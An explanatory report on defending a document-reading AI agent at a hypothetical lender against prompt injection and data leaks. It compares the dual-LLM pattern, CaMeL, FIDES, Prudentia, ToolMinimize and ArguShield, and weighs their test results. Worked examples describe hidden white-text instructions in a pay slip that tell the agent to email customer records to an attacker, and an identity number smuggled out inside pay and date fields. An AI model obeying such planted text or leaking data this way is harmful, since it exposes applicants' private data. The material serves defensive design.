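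Anthropic replies that these tests deliberately favour the attacker by letting them practise on the exact scenarios. Real attackers usually don't know how a company has set up its agent, and repeated attempts make them more likely to be caught. This is a fair point about the lender's internal prompts and tools, but it is weaker if the attacker can tell when an attempt has worked, for example because the stolen data arrives on their server.

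Supporters also don't claim that stopping instructions is enough by itself. Screening makes each attempt take more effort and reduces the number that reach the model. If screening stopped nine in ten injected files and the model obeyed one in 500 of the rest, only one in 5,000 would succeed. A fraudster who has to invent an applicant for every file might well give up, and the lender can block the sender of any flagged file.

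That multiplication assumes the layers fail independently, which the evidence only partly supports. Anthropic's safeguards include probes that inspect the results of tool calls for injected instructions before the model acts on them. In the coding test, the probes cut the attack success rate against Opus 5 by about two-thirds. Against Mythos 5 they barely changed it, from 0.45% to 0.41%, and the number of breached scenarios rose from 8 to 11, perhaps by chance. A single disguise may also defeat several layers. A visible line that reads like a routine payroll note could get past the hidden-text check, the classifier and the model.

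The Decoder based its headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, on the web browsing result, in which no attacks succeeded, but the article also mentions OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Anthropic achieved this result by combining its probes with a second classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. Without these safeguards, attackers breached 11 of the 129 scenarios. The best result in the system card therefore depends partly on a safeguard that blocks the action after the model has begun to follow a planted instruction.

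## The case for limiting what the agent can read and return

Supporters of limiting access assume that the model will sometimes follow a planted instruction, however well its developer trained it. They therefore build the system so that the model can read little and has nowhere to send what it reads. In Anthropic's browsing test, a classifier had to recognise dangerous tool calls before it could block them. Supporters of limiting access consider it safer to give the agent no dangerous tools.

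David C argues for the same position from the history of SQL injection. That attack dates from the 1990s but peaked only around 2010, after developers had built databases into many websites without protecting them. A decade of data leaks led to better defaults, and the attack is now rare. He warns that companies risk a similar wave of breaches as they add language models to most of their applications, and this time there may be no complete fix.

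He therefore tells developers to plan for the worst case, in which anyone who can get text in front of the model can use its tools directly. If the lender wouldn't give a stranger its customer look-up and its email account, it shouldn't give both to a model that reads strangers' pay slips. He accepts that training and marking make attacks harder, but he wants designs to rely more on safeguards in ordinary code, which apply the same rule however an attacker words the text. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool if a company can't accept the remaining risk.

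David C also cites a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The lender's agent shouldn't be able to search for other customers while it reads Dana's pay slip, because Dana can't. A cautious lender would go further and give the agent only a stranger's privileges, since a fraudster may have written the file Dana uploaded.

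### Least privilege for the lender

The principle of least privilege is that each part of a system should have only the access its job requires. The lender could apply it by starting a new session for each document, so that the model never has Dana's pay slip and bank statement in its context together. The developer would fix the field list in code, where no text in a document can add to it. The developer would also remove the model's access to the customer look-up and every way of sending messages or web requests.

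The income check would still work, because ordinary software can do the tasks the model no longer does. The lender's website records which account uploaded the pay slip, so code can fetch Dana's record by account number after the model has finished. Code can also email her from a template, using the address on file.

The fraudster's doctored pay slip can no longer make the agent request an extra field, look up other employees of Harrow Mills or email anyone. It can still make the model report the wrong pay or copy the identity number into the employer field. But the fraudster wrote the document, so the model can reveal little from it that they don't already know. Bank statements are a bigger concern, because someone who sends Dana a small payment can plant text in its reference line, which then appears among transactions the sender has never seen.

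With these limits, the system is hardly an agent, but the lender may not need one. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) advises developers to skip the protections it describes when an agent has no privileged tools, because the worst outcome is then a wrong answer rather than a wrong action. More elaborate designs are for operators who want the model to keep some of its tools, for example to request missing documents from applicants.

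### Separating reading from acting

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the work between two models. A privileged model takes requests from the user and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools, and the developer assumes that it could start following an attacker's instructions at any moment. An ordinary program called the controller passes work between them.

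Suppose a loan officer asks for a summary of Dana's pay slip. The privileged model sends the controller instructions to fetch the file, store it as $VAR1 and have the quarantined model summarise it. The controller stores the summary as $VAR2 and displays it to the loan officer. The privileged model receives only the two variable names, so a command in the pay slip can't reach it.

Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories, such as "pay slip" or "bank statement", the controller can check that its answer is one of them and pass it on.

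He called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets raw text reach the privileged model removes the protection. The loan officer also still reads the summary, which could contain a request aimed at a person, such as to copy text into a website.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs, including Willison's. All six are meant to make it impossible for untrusted input to trigger a harmful action once an agent has taken it in. The researchers doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models, so each design restricts what the agent can do.

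| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, because the model reads no documents |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any data | Change the contents of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted result | Change the result for its own document |
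| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads the data for a model that has them | Change the values that the reading model produces |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the data | Change values inside the program |
| Context minimisation | Software removes text, such as the user's request, once it has served its purpose | Influence any step before the removal |

Map-reduce is the design pattern closest to document extraction. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. In a naive version, instructions in one malicious file could make the agent read other files and send them to the attacker. In the map-reduce version, a separate model reads each file and returns only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can still get a malicious file included in the batch, but could have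 done the same with a real invoice.

They also describe a CV screener in which a separate model converts each CV to a fixed format, with entries such as years of experience. An applicant can trick the model into overstating their own experience but can't lower a rival's score. If the lender worked this way, a planted line in one applicant's pay slip could not affect anyone else's application.

### CaMeL

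Willison's split protects the choice of tools better than the values that go into them. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains this flaw, which Google DeepMind researchers found. In the example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model reads the notes to find the address. If an attacker has planted text in the notes, the quarantined model can return the attacker's address, and the privileged model will send the document there without seeing the planted text.

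The researchers' own system, CaMeL, has the privileged model write its plan as a short program before anything reads the data. For the lender, the program might look like this:

```
slip = read_document(application.pay_slip)
fields = ask_quarantined_model("Extract the pay details", slip, schema=PayFields)
save_record(application.id, fields)
```

CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, which tracks how values derive from one another. The `fields` value comes from the pay slip, so it inherits the pay slip's tags, called capabilities, which record where data came from and who may read it. The application number comes from the lender's own system and stays trusted. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. The lender's policy could let `save_record` store untrusted fields but require an application number that no document has influenced. In the example with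 Bob, the policy could allow known addresses and require the user's approval for any other.

CaMeL also improves privacy, because the model that writes the program never receives the documents, and neither does the company that hosts it. The quarantined model has a simpler task, so it can be a small model running on the operator's own machine. A small model may follow planted instructions more often. This matters less when the model has no tools, but it could still return more wrong values to the lender.

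"Defeating Prompt Injections by Design" states that CaMeL, the system it introduces, does not fully solve prompt injection. Users have to write and maintain the policies, and people who see too many approval requests start accepting them without reading them.

### FIDES

A CaMeL program can't change its planned steps in response to something in a document. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible system from Microsoft. Like CaMeL, FIDES hides untrusted text behind variable names, but it lets the planning model open a variable, subject to tighter restrictions on what the model can do afterwards.

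Each piece of data in FIDES carries an integrity label, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists the people who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any part of it is, and only people who may read every part may read the result. Suppose Dana and the loan officer may read her pay slip, while the loan officer and the fraud team may read another customer's record. A message that draws on both may go only to the people on both lists:

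{Dana, loan officer} ∩ {loan officer, fraud team} = {loan officer}

FIDES checks these labels before every tool call. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) set out two rules that they consider sufficient for most purposes. An action with consequences, such as a payment, may go ahead only if no untrusted text has influenced the decision to take it. A call that sends data out may go ahead if it meets that condition or if every recipient is allowed to read the data.

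### One malicious pay slip

Suppose the lender keeps all four of its agent's tools and now runs the agent on FIDES. The doctored pay slip contains instructions in white text to look up everyone who works at Harrow Mills and email their records to a false payroll address.

1. The loan officer asks the agent to extract Dana's pay details, save them and send them to the credit-scoring partner. The planning model's context is trusted.
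2. The planning model calls the document tool. Because the pay slip is untrusted, FIDES stores its text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
3. The planning model asks a quarantined model to fill in the schema from that variable. The quarantined model reads the white text and may try to obey it, but it has no tools and can only fill in fields. FIDES stores the result as another untrusted variable.
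4. The planning model saves the fields and sends them to the partner by referring to the new variable. It has read nothing from the pay slip, so its context is still trusted and FIDES allows both calls.

The attempt to steal other customers' records has failed. But if the quarantined model wrote Dana's identity number after her employer's name, the partner now has it. FIDES allows the call because the tool and the recipient were chosen in a trusted context, even though the contents are untrusted. The employer's name and the identity number came from the same block of text, so their labels don't distinguish them. FIDES can label fields separately when a tool returns them separately, but here the quarantined model separates them.

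The attack gets further if the quarantined model returns no employer name and the planning model opens the pay slip to look for it. This puts the white text in the planning model's context, and FIDES marks that context as untrusted. The model may follow the text's instructions and call the look-up tool, which the lender's policy might allow because a look-up only reads data. Sending the email would then break both rules, because the context contains untrusted text and the false payroll address doesn't belong to anyone on the list of readers. FIDES blocks the email or asks the loan officer to approve it. Microsoft describes a similar attack in which an agent that handles bug reports reads a secret file but can't post its contents publicly.

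The planning model could have avoided the danger by asking the quarantined model a yes/no question, such as whether the page names an employer. FIDES can let the planning model see the answer because a single yes or no is very unlikely to carry an attack.

Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which covers the data the agent sends directly. If the agent follows a given series of steps, changing only the secret data can't change what an attacker observes. The guarantee doesn't cover what the attacker can learn from the choice of steps. If the agent emails applicants only when their balance is low, anyone who sees that it sent an email learns that the balance is low. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes the same problem in CaMeL, using the example of a program that reads a secret number and contacts a website that many times. Anyone with the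 site's access logs can count the requests and learn the number.

### Test results

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o for 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals. With policy checks off, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. FIDES reduced that to 21 by hiding untrusted text from the model. With the checks on, no attacks succeeded against either agent.

Two choices in the test make its count of zero successful attacks weaker evidence for extraction. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successful attacks on FIDES with the checks on, which the researchers discounted after reading the cases. The kinds they discounted include attacks that changed the text without changing the agent's actions or breaking confidentiality. That is reasonable in a study of hijacked agents, but for the lender, changed text means false data in a customer's record. The researchers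 also labelled as untrusted every data field that any of the benchmark's attacks used, so no attack could arrive through a field they had forgotten. The lender can't do the same because it has no list of the fields attackers will use.

The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed with no attack under way.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
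|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES completed barely half as many banking tasks as the unprotected agent. Many of those tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the checks are meant to prevent. The drop would probably be smaller for the lender, because it never wants its agent to do this and its steps are the same for every pay slip. Costa and colleagues also found that FIDES did better with a stronger planning model. With the checks switched off to isolate the effect of the extra complexity of hiding text, FIDES running on OpenAI's o1 completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the ordinary agent.

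There is less evidence on CaMeL. Tallam and Miller give its completion rate on AgentDojo as 67%, but they cite a different paper for that figure, so it needs checking against the original.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons like the one in the table are unfair to these defences. Real products often require a person to approve every consequential action, while the unprotected agent in the comparison acts without approval. They therefore measured what share of tasks each agent could finish without approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that needed approval for every consequential action finished 24.3%, FIDES finished 50.1%, and their improved version, Prudentia, finished 59.1%. Prudentia gives the planning model the rules, so it can avoid opening a variable when this would block a later step.

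This is a good argument for a company whose staff already approve each action, but it is weaker for the lender, which wants an unattended agent and would still see two in five of these tasks fail.

Results on simpler tasks are more encouraging. Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on simulated websites, where the agent had to post a comment or vote for a post on pages that also contained text meant to divert it. Attackers diverted an ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and website. They never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks in every comparison. On one site, o3-mini's completion rate rose from 25% to 58.3% because planted text no longer confused the planning model. These tasks resemble extraction in that the agent could plan its steps without reading the untrusted text.

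### How much data a strict schema can carry

These designs often rely on restricted outputs to make an untrusted result safe. Costa and colleagues rank output types by how much information they can carry, from yes/no answers up to free text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a medical chatbot whose summary of symptoms has no open-ended fields, and conclude that this prevents prompt injection. They are right that ticked boxes can't give the next model an instruction. But a schema too restrictive to carry an instruction may still leak an identity number, which is much shorter than most instructions.

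The capacity of a field depends on how many different values it accepts:

capacity in bits = log₂(number of possible values)

| Field or secret | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answer | 2 | 1 |
| Date within one year | 365 | 8.5 |
| Amount up to 99,999.99 | 10 million | 23.3 |
| Nine-digit identity number | 1 billion | 29.9 |
| Ten-digit amount | 10 billion | 33.2 |
| Employer name, 40 letters or spaces | 27⁴⁰ | 190 |

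A nine-digit identity number fits in a pay field that accepts ten-digit amounts. The model could return 123-45-6789 as monthly pay of 1,234,567.89, and format validation would accept it. If the lender limits pay to 99,999.99, the pay field alone is too small to hold the number, but pay and pay date together allow 3.65 billion combinations, enough to encode any nine-digit number. For example, pay of 12,345.67 on 30 March, the 89th day of the year, looks ordinary but encodes all nine digits.

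The lender could tighten the schema further. It already knows Dana's name, so the model only needs to report whether the name on the pay slip matches. The lender could also replace the typed employer name with a choice from a register of, say, a million companies, which carries about 20 bits. The four pay slip fields would then carry about 53 bits in total, enough for one identity number but not two, compared with 190 bits in the old employer field alone.

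These figures are upper limits. The model has to follow an instruction to encode the number, and the attacker needs access to the output to decode it. The encoding also replaces the real pay with a false figure. The lender might notice this or catch it through source grounding, which checks that each value appears at a stated place in the right document. Costa and colleagues left output constraints out of the version of FIDES they tested, so their results don't show how well type limits work in practice.

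Type limits should work better against accidental over-disclosure than against attacks. A model might mention an employee's medical leave in a notes field, but it is unlikely to encode that information in a pay date by accident. Removing free text should therefore prevent many accidental leaks, provided the schema lists only fields the task needs. An attacker can still extract some data through the remaining fields, though less of it, and can still cause the model to return false values in the right format.

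### What the limits cost

The most obvious loss is the notes field. Without it, the model's output can't include Dana's medical leave, which would show the loan officer why her pay dropped and might help her application. The lender could add a yes/no field for irregular pay and have a person read the flagged pay slips, but this only covers problems the developer anticipated.

Tasks that need several documents are also harder. The lender may want to check that the pay on Dana's pay slip reached her bank account. If the model also extracts the deposits from her bank statement, code can compare the amounts. It is harder to write code that determines whether "HRW MILLS SAL 0926" on the statement means Harrow Mills Ltd. The lender could give a quarantined model only those two strings and accept only a yes or no, but the lender's developer has to build a separate step for every such comparison.

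This takes engineering work, and small omissions can undo it. In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to its software kit for building agents. If a developer forgets to label a tool, FIDES treats data from that tool as trusted and public. If the lender forgot to label its look-up tool, the rule about who may read the data wouldn't stop customer records from going out. Microsoft is asking developers whether to make untrusted the default, which seems the safer choice for a lender.

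Using two models also takes more time and money. Tallam and Miller estimate that CaMeL doubles the number of model calls, and that processing ten emails could take more than ten seconds. That delay would matter in a live chat but hardly at all for a loan application. To save money, they suggest putting many texts into one prompt, for example to extract the amounts from 100 receipts together. The lender should avoid this with documents from different customers, because one malicious receipt could affect the values extracted from the other 99.

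Human approval also burdens users, and reducing the number of requests can make each one riskier. Prudentia can ask the user to endorse a whole document as trusted, so that a list of ten jobs in an email needs one approval instead of ten. But a loan officer who endorses Dana's pay slip can't see the white text on it, which becomes trusted along with everything else. Approving individual actions is safer because the loan officer can see what the agent is about to do, such as emailing customer records to an unfamiliar address.

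## The case for checking each value before it leaves

If Dana's identity number reaches the credit-scoring partner, the harm is the same whether the cause was a fraudster's hidden text, a forgotten entry in the field schema or a model that returned more than the task required. Supporters of checking outgoing values therefore define a leak as sending a value to a recipient without a purpose that justifies it, whatever the cause. Under this definition, the check belongs at the point where the value leaves.

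They also distinguish permission to read data from permission to pass it on. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of how agents disclose data through tool calls, gives the example of a postal address. An agent may use the address to arrange a delivery but shouldn't include it in a product-support request. The study accepts a disclosure only if it is appropriate for the recipient and the user's task requires it. In the earlier example, FIDES let the identity number reach the partner, but a check on each value would also test whether the partner needs it.

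Some systems check earlier. *PrivacySkills* (2026) lists one called AirGapAgent, which filters a user's data before the agent receives it. Filtering that early is harder for the lender, because its model has to read the whole pay slip to find the fields it needs.

### Privacy as a flow that fits its setting

Much of this research builds on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she argued that people should gather and pass on information in ways that suit the setting and obey its norms. She proposed the theory because existing ones did not deal satisfactorily with surveillance in public places, where much of the information is already visible.

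*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, its subject (the person it is about), the type of information and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes, such as consent or confidentiality. If the lender sends Dana's pay to the credit-scoring partner with her consent, all five are clear.

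Changing one of them can make an acceptable flow unacceptable. Nissenbaum points out that people don't ask co-workers about their salaries, but landlords expect tenants to share financial details. The information is similar, so an agent can't rely on a fixed list of sensitive fields to decide whether to send it.

Norms can come from law or custom, and Nissenbaum favors established ones by default. She would still accept a new practice if it better served the interests of the people affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. Medical confidentiality serves the purposes of medicine because patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or avoid them.

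*Privacy Conductor* (2026), which applies the theory to software that retrieves documents, requires all five parts of a flow to conform to the norms. Nissenbaum allows designers to treat some parts as fixed in a system with a narrow job, which leaves less to check. The lender is always the sender and the applicant is usually the subject, so the lender's check can focus on the type of information, the recipient and the condition. Bank statements are an exception because they also contain information about other people, who haven't agreed to any of this.

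Under Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, sending an unneeded value is not wrong if the setting's norms allow the recipient to have it. Supporters of value checks usually also check whether the value is needed, as *The Claws in Plain Sight* does. This stricter combination makes sense for the lender, partly because the law requires it.

### The legal duties and their limits

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR; EU, 2016) requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to process it further in ways incompatible with them. Its data minimisation principle also requires the data to be "limited to what is necessary" for those purposes. Under Article 25, organisations must ensure that, by default, they process only the data needed for each specific purpose. This duty covers how much data they collect, how far they process it, how long they store it and who can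 access it.

If the GDPR covers the lender, a check on outgoing values can't satisfy these duties on its own. The check doesn't cover an identity number that sits unused in the lender's own database, though the lender may have no good reason to store it. The regulation also doesn't list the fields an income check needs, so the lender has to choose them, and software can only enforce that choice.

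The EU is revising the GDPR. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, member states agreed a negotiating position in October 2026 that keeps the current definition of personal data. They also added safeguards to a proposed exemption that would let organisations process sensitive data when they develop and operate AI. Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament has its own position.

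US health privacy rules contain a similar "minimum necessary" standard. *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services, says that covered entities, such as hospitals, must take reasonable steps to limit the health information they use, disclose or request. The National Committee on Vital and Health Statistics (2016), an advisory body, explained that the standard exists because people care whether others share any of their data, and how much.

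The standard has six exceptions, including disclosures to a health care provider for treatment, disclosures to the patient, and disclosures the patient has authorised. It doesn't bind an ordinary lender, but it is a useful model for one. HHS lets organisations handle routine disclosures under a standard protocol but requires them to review unusual ones individually. The lender could likewise write one rule for its regular delivery of fields to the partner and have a person review anything else.

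A US health organisation may also rely on a requester's claim to need the data, if this is reasonable and the requester is, for example, a public official or another covered entity. An agent has no such basis for relying on a claim in a pay slip that the identity number is a required field.

### Scoring and rewriting a tool call

*ToolMinimize*, the study that found frequent over-sharing in everyday tool calls, also presents software to reduce it. The software sits between the agent and its tools and processes each call in four steps:

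1. It classifies the personal data in the call into ten categories, such as health, location and direct identifiers.
2. It calculates a privacy cost for the call.
3. It analyses the tool's schema and purpose to decide which data the tool needs.
4. It rewrites the call by removing values, making them less specific, replacing them with invented ones or shortening them.

The cost is a sum over every item of personal data the software detects:

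privacy cost = Σ (sensitivity × exposure × necessity)

Sensitivity runs from 1 for vague contextual hints to 4 for health, financial and identifying data. Exposure depends on who runs the tool. It is 0.2 for software on the user's own device, 0.5 for a remote service from the same provider, 0.8 for an outside company with a data agreement and 1.0 for one without. The necessity factor is 1 when the tool doesn't need the item and 0 when it does, the reverse of what its name suggests.

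In the study's main example, a user asks about the weather near their oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York. The agent sends the centre's name and full address to an outside weather service.

| Item sent | Sensitivity | Exposure | Necessity factor | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the cancer centre | 4 | 1.0 | 1 | 4 |
| Street address | 3 | 1.0 | 1 | 3 |
| ZIP code | 3 | 1.0 | 1 | 3 |
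| Total | | | | 10 |

The weather service needs only a city, so the software changes the location to "New York, NY". Because the service needs it, the city's necessity factor is 0 and the total cost falls from 10 to 0, even though the service still receives location data. By the same formula, sending Dana's identity number to a credit-scoring partner with a data agreement would have a total cost of 4 × 0.8 × 1 = 3.2.

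The formula is better for comparing defences than for measuring harm. It adds items separately, although a name and an illness together reveal more than either does alone. The researchers changed the weights in 110 ways and always got the same ranking of defences. But when three language models rated the severity of individual calls, their ratings barely correlated with the formula's scores. The researchers attribute this to the models giving nearly every call a high rating.

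In a test on 307 calls from three live models, the software reduced the cost by 81% to 92%. Every rewritten call still had the right format and the required fields, but that doesn't guarantee a useful result. When the researchers ran 20 scenarios against simulated tools, 16 gave equivalent results and four failed. All four were map requests from which the software had removed addresses that the map needed.

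Rewriting still looks better than blocking. The researchers compared their software with a checker that blocked any call carrying highly sensitive data to an outside company, and the checker let only 3% of scenarios through. Blocking would disrupt an ordinary workload less, because it contains less private data than these scenarios.

The lender would have to state in each tool's schema the minimum data the tool needs. Otherwise, the software generally treats required fields as necessary and optional ones as unnecessary. If a developer left the identity number in the schema as a required field, it would get a necessity factor of 0, and the software could pass it on without penalty. The researchers estimate that writing the extra descriptions takes 5 to 15 minutes per tool, which is little work for catching this mistake.

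### Keep, ask or hide

Fu and Fu (2026), in *ArguShield*, present a system that makes a separate decision about each value in a tool call. It uses three kinds of evidence:

- **Where the value came from.** The software compares the value with the user's request, stored profile, earlier tool results and retrieved documents. It marks a value that matches none of them as inferred or unknown.
- **Whether the task needs it.** A value can be required, merely useful, unsupported by the request or in conflict with it.
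- **Whether this recipient may have it.** A clinic may need a medical note that a delivery company should never receive.

The software then applies fixed rules to the evidence to decide what to do with each value. It keeps a value in the call only if the source, the task and the recipient all justify sending it. If the value might help but nobody has authorised its release, the software holds it back and asks the user. It hides a value that has no reliable source, that the task doesn't support or that the recipient shouldn't have. The rest of the call can go ahead.

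For each field, the software also logs its location in the call, the evidence and the decision. This log could help the lender meet its GDPR duty to demonstrate compliance, and it doesn't need to contain the values themselves.

Fu and Fu tested the system on 120 invented tasks, 40 each in travel, shopping and healthcare. Half were standard tasks and half were high-risk ones with stricter limits on what the agent could send. They used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.7-Code and Qwen3.7-Plus. Their main measure is the share of values that needed approval or should have stayed private but were sent without anyone being asked. They also tried a prompt-only guard, which adds a privacy instruction but doesn't inspect the resulting call. The table gives averages across the four models.

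| Protection | Unauthorised release, standard | Tasks completed, standard | Unauthorised release, high-risk | Tasks completed, high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Prompt-only guard | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| ArguShield | 0.09 | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.97 |

The prompt-only guard leaked slightly less than ArguShield but failed a quarter of the standard tasks, presumably because the models also withheld data the tools needed. The failure rate varied a lot between models. With the guard, DeepSeek completed only 55% of standard tasks, while Qwen completed 87% and leaked about as little as it did with ArguShield. An operator should therefore try a privacy instruction on its own model before buying or building a more complicated defense.

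ArguShield's completion rate assumes that the user approves every request, but its advantage doesn't depend on that approval. When Fu and Fu simulated a user who refused every request, ArguShield still completed 93% of standard tasks.

The drop from 0.84 to 0.09 is weaker evidence for checking each value than it appears. An unprotected agent can't ask the user for approval, so the test counts every value that needed approval as an unauthorised release, even if most users would have agreed to send it. Fu and Fu also wrote both the release rules and the labels that define a correct decision, so the rules are likely to match the labels.

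Their tests on other people's material are more convincing. With tool descriptions from 26 public servers, unauthorised release fell from 0.84 to 0.03. On 123 of the web tasks by Zharmagambetov and colleagues, it fell from 0.75 to 0.13, although the agent still leaked something in one task in five. Those web tasks barely test the check on recipients because, as *PrivacyFlow* (2026) points out, any use of the sensitive data counts as a leak, whoever receives it.

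Fu and Fu also removed each kind of evidence in turn. Unauthorised release rose most without the check on recipients and rose sharply without the check on sources. Removing the check on need made little difference to leaks but led to more requests for approval.

### The lender's fields

Suppose the lender's agreement with the credit-scoring partner covers an applicant's name, employer, pay and pay date, but requires the applicant's consent before the lender sends a bank balance. Suppose the model has also written Dana's identity number in a "notes" field. The table applies the three questions to the delivery.

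| Value | Where did it come from? | Does the task need it? | May the partner have it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Pay slip | Yes | Yes | Keep |
| Employer | Pay slip | Yes | Yes | Keep |
| Monthly pay | Pay slip | Yes | Yes | Keep |
| Pay date | Pay slip | Yes | Yes | Keep |
| Closing balance | Bank statement | Yes | With Dana's consent | Ask |
| Identity number in "notes" | Pay slip | No | No | Hide |

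The identity number passes the first question because it is on the pay slip, and format validation would also accept it. The check stops it because the partner neither needs it nor has a right to it.

Loosely defined text fields are common in agent tools. Fu and Fu cite a count in which 36.9% of 2,344 tool descriptions for OpenAI's custom GPTs had at least one, such as "query", "notes" or "context".

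A note that mixes useful and private data is harder to handle because ArguShield makes one decision for the whole field. If the model wrote "Pay fell in June, ID 000-00-0000", hiding the ID number would also remove the explanation of Dana's pay. *ToolMinimize* describes an optional extension that asks GPT-4o whether the task needs each item of personal data, then cuts only the unneeded items from the text. This made a large difference to emails and messages, where the basic version had removed nothing because it treated the whole body as necessary. The basic version typically takes under 2 milliseconds per call, and the extension adds about 0.8 seconds, a delay the lender could easily accept.

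### Data that the software does not recognise

A check that looks for sensitive data can remove only what it recognises. The basic version of *ToolMinimize* found only 43.5% of direct identifiers, such as social security numbers, email addresses and phone numbers. Adding a language-processing tool that recognises names raised this to 73.9%. The reported reductions in privacy cost count only detected items, so they overstate how well the software protects data.

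The patterns also target US formats, so a lender elsewhere would have to write its own. The lender's job is easier in one respect, because it knows exactly what its country's identity numbers look like. If it already has Dana's number, it can also search outgoing text for that number.

Pattern matching is unlikely to identify every clinic on a bank statement or detect that regular payments to one imply an illness. *ToolMinimize* includes a component for such implied data, with a list of sensitive facilities, but in one test that component accounted for only 4 of the 464 items the software detected. The cancer centre example is therefore a better illustration of what the researchers want the software to do than of how often it succeeds.

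ArguShield has an advantage here because it requires a reason to release a value instead of a reason to block it. It could withhold a clinic's name because the task doesn't need it, even without recognising that the name is medical. But it also handles vague information poorly. On standard tasks, it wrongly released 55% of the low-consequence values it should have held back, such as preferences, schedules and contextual details, compared with 2% of high-consequence values, including medical and financial data and government identity numbers.

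The lender shouldn't rely too much on that 2%, since another breakdown in the same paper gives 6% for ID values and 8% for medical ones. The categories may not match exactly, but Fu and Fu don't explain the difference.

Encoding can also disguise a value. *ToolMinimize* tested its software on ten ways of disguising personal data. After a decoder for one common format was added, the software detected nine, missing only data split across several fields. A model splits data this way when it hides part of an identity number in the pay field and the rest in the pay date.

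Checking where values came from should work better against encoded values. Pay of 12,345.67 might look normal, but that amount doesn't appear on Dana's pay slip, so ArguShield should mark it as having no reliable source and hide it. An attacker who doesn't know the identity number can't print the matching amount on the page in advance. Fu and Fu didn't test encoded values, so this remains a reasonable expectation.

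### Wrong decisions and too many questions

People disagree about what a recipient needs. *Say Something Else* (2026) argues that fixed filters are not enough, because the same detail may be fine to tell a close friend, risky to tell a manager and unnecessary in a housing matter. The lender has less of this problem than a general assistant, since it sends the same fields to the same partner every day and can agree on the rules in advance. It would still have to decide whether to mention Dana's medical leave when explaining her lower pay, and reasonable loan officers could disagree about that.

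Most of ArguShield's remaining errors were too cautious. In 43% of its wrong decisions it withheld a value that it should have sent or asked about, in 39% it asked for approval unnecessarily, and in 18% it released too much. *ToolMinimize* also unnecessarily rewrote 10% of harmless calls in a test of 20. Such errors can also harm the person the check is meant to protect. For example, if the lender doesn't receive Dana's pay figure, that could delay her loan.

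ArguShield asked for approval of about one value in five. At that rate, a delivery of five fields would produce an average of one approval request per application, and a busy loan officer would soon start approving the requests without reading them. Fu and Fu used simulated approvals, so they couldn't measure this behavior. They found that approving at most one value per call cut approvals by about 41% without reducing the number of tasks completed.

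The loan officer may also be the wrong person to ask. Users in Fu and Fu's tasks generally decide about their own data, but the data in the lender's system belongs to Dana, and a loan officer's click isn't her consent. The lender could ask her once, when she applies, and withhold any value that her answer doesn't cover. Task completion fell only slightly when the simulated user refused every request, which suggests that withholding these values would prevent few tasks from being completed.

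### Leaks that an attacker causes

Supporters claim that a check on outgoing values works whatever caused the leak, but they have tested it mainly on accidental leaks. *ToolMinimize* excludes prompt injection from its scope and refers readers to FIDES and CaMeL instead. Fu and Fu mention injection as a risk but describe no test with an attacker.

The claim is plausible for simple attacks. A planted line may make the model add the identity number to a delivery, but it doesn't change the lender's rule about what the partner may receive. The fraudster could do better by attacking the check itself. The *ToolMinimize* extension gives GPT-4o the contents of a text field, so planted wording copied into that field might make GPT-4o treat the number as necessary. Fixed rules in code avoid this weakness, as long as the software doesn't take its task description from the document.

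The check also has to cover every way a value can leave the agent. ArguShield inspects calls to outside tools but not the agent's final answers, shared memory or messages between agents. If the lender checked only deliveries to the partner, planted text could still make the model put the number in a summary or pass it to another agent.

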